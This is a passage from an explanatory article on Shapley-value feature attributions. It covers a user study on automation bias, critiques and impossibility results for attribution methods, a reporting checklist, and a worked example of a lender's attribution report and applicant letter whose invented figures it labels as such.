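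None of the variants reliably improved accuracy, but some made participants more confident. Conditional attributions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but hardly changed the odds of a correct decision. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the conditional rule, the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.4 for the odds ratio of a correct decision, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

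The attributions were also approximations, because the researchers trained neural networks to imitate KernelSHAP's results for each variant so that they could produce attributions quickly. The networks' top feature matched KernelSHAP's in 80% of cases for whole rows but only 63% for the conditional rule. Participants' ratings of the conditional explanations may partly reflect these errors.

Standard technical scores did not predict which explanations participants found clear. One such score measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed in order of their attributions. Explanations that used the reference row of zeros did best on this score, but participants rated them the least clear.

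### Objections to Shapley explanations in general

Some critics argue that no value function can fix Shapley explanations. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object that the Shapley value gives explanations mathematical properties that people may not expect. They add that attempts to fix this bring new complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. The alternatives to the marginal rule in earlier sections support this second point, since each needs something extra, such as an estimated distribution or a causal graph.

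Kumar and colleagues also compare Shapley explanations with research on what people want from an explanation. They conclude that the underlying game does not match the proposed uses of Shapley values, and they advise against these explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two value functions is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in the right context. This is a good answer to the charge that the choice is arbitrary, but it does not address the objection about what people need. An analyst can choose the right rule and still give someone an unhelpful number, and the study with analysts found no reliable gain in accuracy from any variant. The two positions are fairly close in practice, since choosing a rule by purpose also means using Shapley values only where their interpretation is clear.

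*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that, for moderately flexible models, one cannot conclude that users of a complete and linear attribution method do better than random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to a changed input. Complete here means that the method satisfies the efficiency axiom, and linear means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The same result holds for advising people how to change a decision and for finding features that a model uses spuriously. Only strong assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm would remove the problem.

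An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and its value in the explained input is 2:

| | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Average | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | −1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Raising the feature to 3 increases model A's output by 1 and reduces model B's by 4, but the attribution is the same for both. With only one feature, the marginal and conditional rules are identical, so choosing between them can't change this.

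The theorem limits what a user can infer from the results of complete and linear attribution methods. Such methods exist, and marginal SHAP is one of them, so Sarpong and Commey read the theorem loosely when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties.

One reply is that the necessary assumptions sometimes hold. In the loan test, the model was linear in the log-odds, and the marginal attributions predicted the effect of each reset exactly. Another reply, from Günther and colleagues, is to publish the attributions with a region around the explained input and a limit on how much each attribution varies within that region. Since the attributions and a constant add up to the prediction, the prediction can vary by no more than the sum of these limits. If a model predicts 0.7 and the limits add up to 0.2, everyone in the region has a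 prediction between 0.5 and 0.9.

This makes the explanation informative, but the provider has to examine the model's behaviour around the input to find the limits, which may be too wide to be useful. Using a random forest, Günther and colleagues found that the attribution of age was positive for some of one patient's 50 nearest neighbours and negative for others, even among people of nearly the same age.

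### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

- The question: the model and the output explained, what counts as a feature, and the reference row or background data.
- The method: the value function, how the coalitions were sampled, which axioms hold, and the size of any approximation error.
- The evidence: a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could apply.

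One sanity check is to randomize the model's weights and recompute the attributions. If the attributions barely change, they can't reveal much about what the model learned.

The checklist comes with a completed example that uses interventional TreeSHAP, with 1,000 reference rows from the training data, to explain a credit model's probability of default. The entry "no sampling error" leaves out any error from the choice of those rows. The example includes a note that two features are correlated but no check of the spliced rows. A report on marginal attributions should cover both points.

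Below is a fuller report for an imaginary lender that refused an applicant. All the figures are invented.

| What to state | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Why is this applicant's predicted risk higher than that of accepted applicants? |
| Model and output | Boosted trees with 12 features; predicted probability of default, 31%; the lender accepts applicants below 10% |
| Value function | Marginal, with absent values taken from whole rows |
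| Background data | 1,000 people drawn at random from the 41,000 accepted in 2025; average predicted risk, 6% |
| Estimator | Interventional TreeSHAP in shap 0.52.0, with the limit on background rows raised to 1,000 |
| Attributions | Debt-to-income ratio, 11 points; recently opened accounts, 8; income, 4; the other nine features together, 2 |
| Sampling error | 95% interval of ±0.7 points for the debt-to-income ratio |
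| Check of spliced rows | A loan officer judged the 20 rows with the highest predictions to be possible applicants |
| Check by refitting | Across ten random seeds, the debt-to-income ratio received 9 to 13 points and income received −1 to 6 |
| Comparison of rules, using all applicants as background | Debt-to-income ratio and income: 9 and 3 points with the marginal rule, 7 and 6 with the conditional rule |
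| Conclusions to avoid | That income raised the predicted risk, when considered separately from debt; that changing a feature would lower the risk by its attribution; that any feature causes default |

The comparison of rules uses all applicants as the background because, as explained above, the conditional rule works badly with only accepted applicants. The last two checks show that the split of the attribution between income and the debt-to-income ratio is uncertain, so the lender could report a combined attribution of 15 points for the two features.

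An auditor could use the whole table, but the applicant needs something shorter. Günther and colleagues argue that the provider of an explanation should say which conclusions it supports, because recipients can't be expected to know. The lender could also run the model on a realistic change and include the result, which the attributions don't provide. The letter might read:

"Compared with people we accepted, your income and debt-to-income ratio raised your predicted risk the most, followed by the number of accounts you opened recently. These results do not show how much your risk would fall if you changed any of these. When we lowered your debt-to-income ratio from 48% to 30% and left everything else the same, your predicted risk was 17%, still above our limit of 10%."
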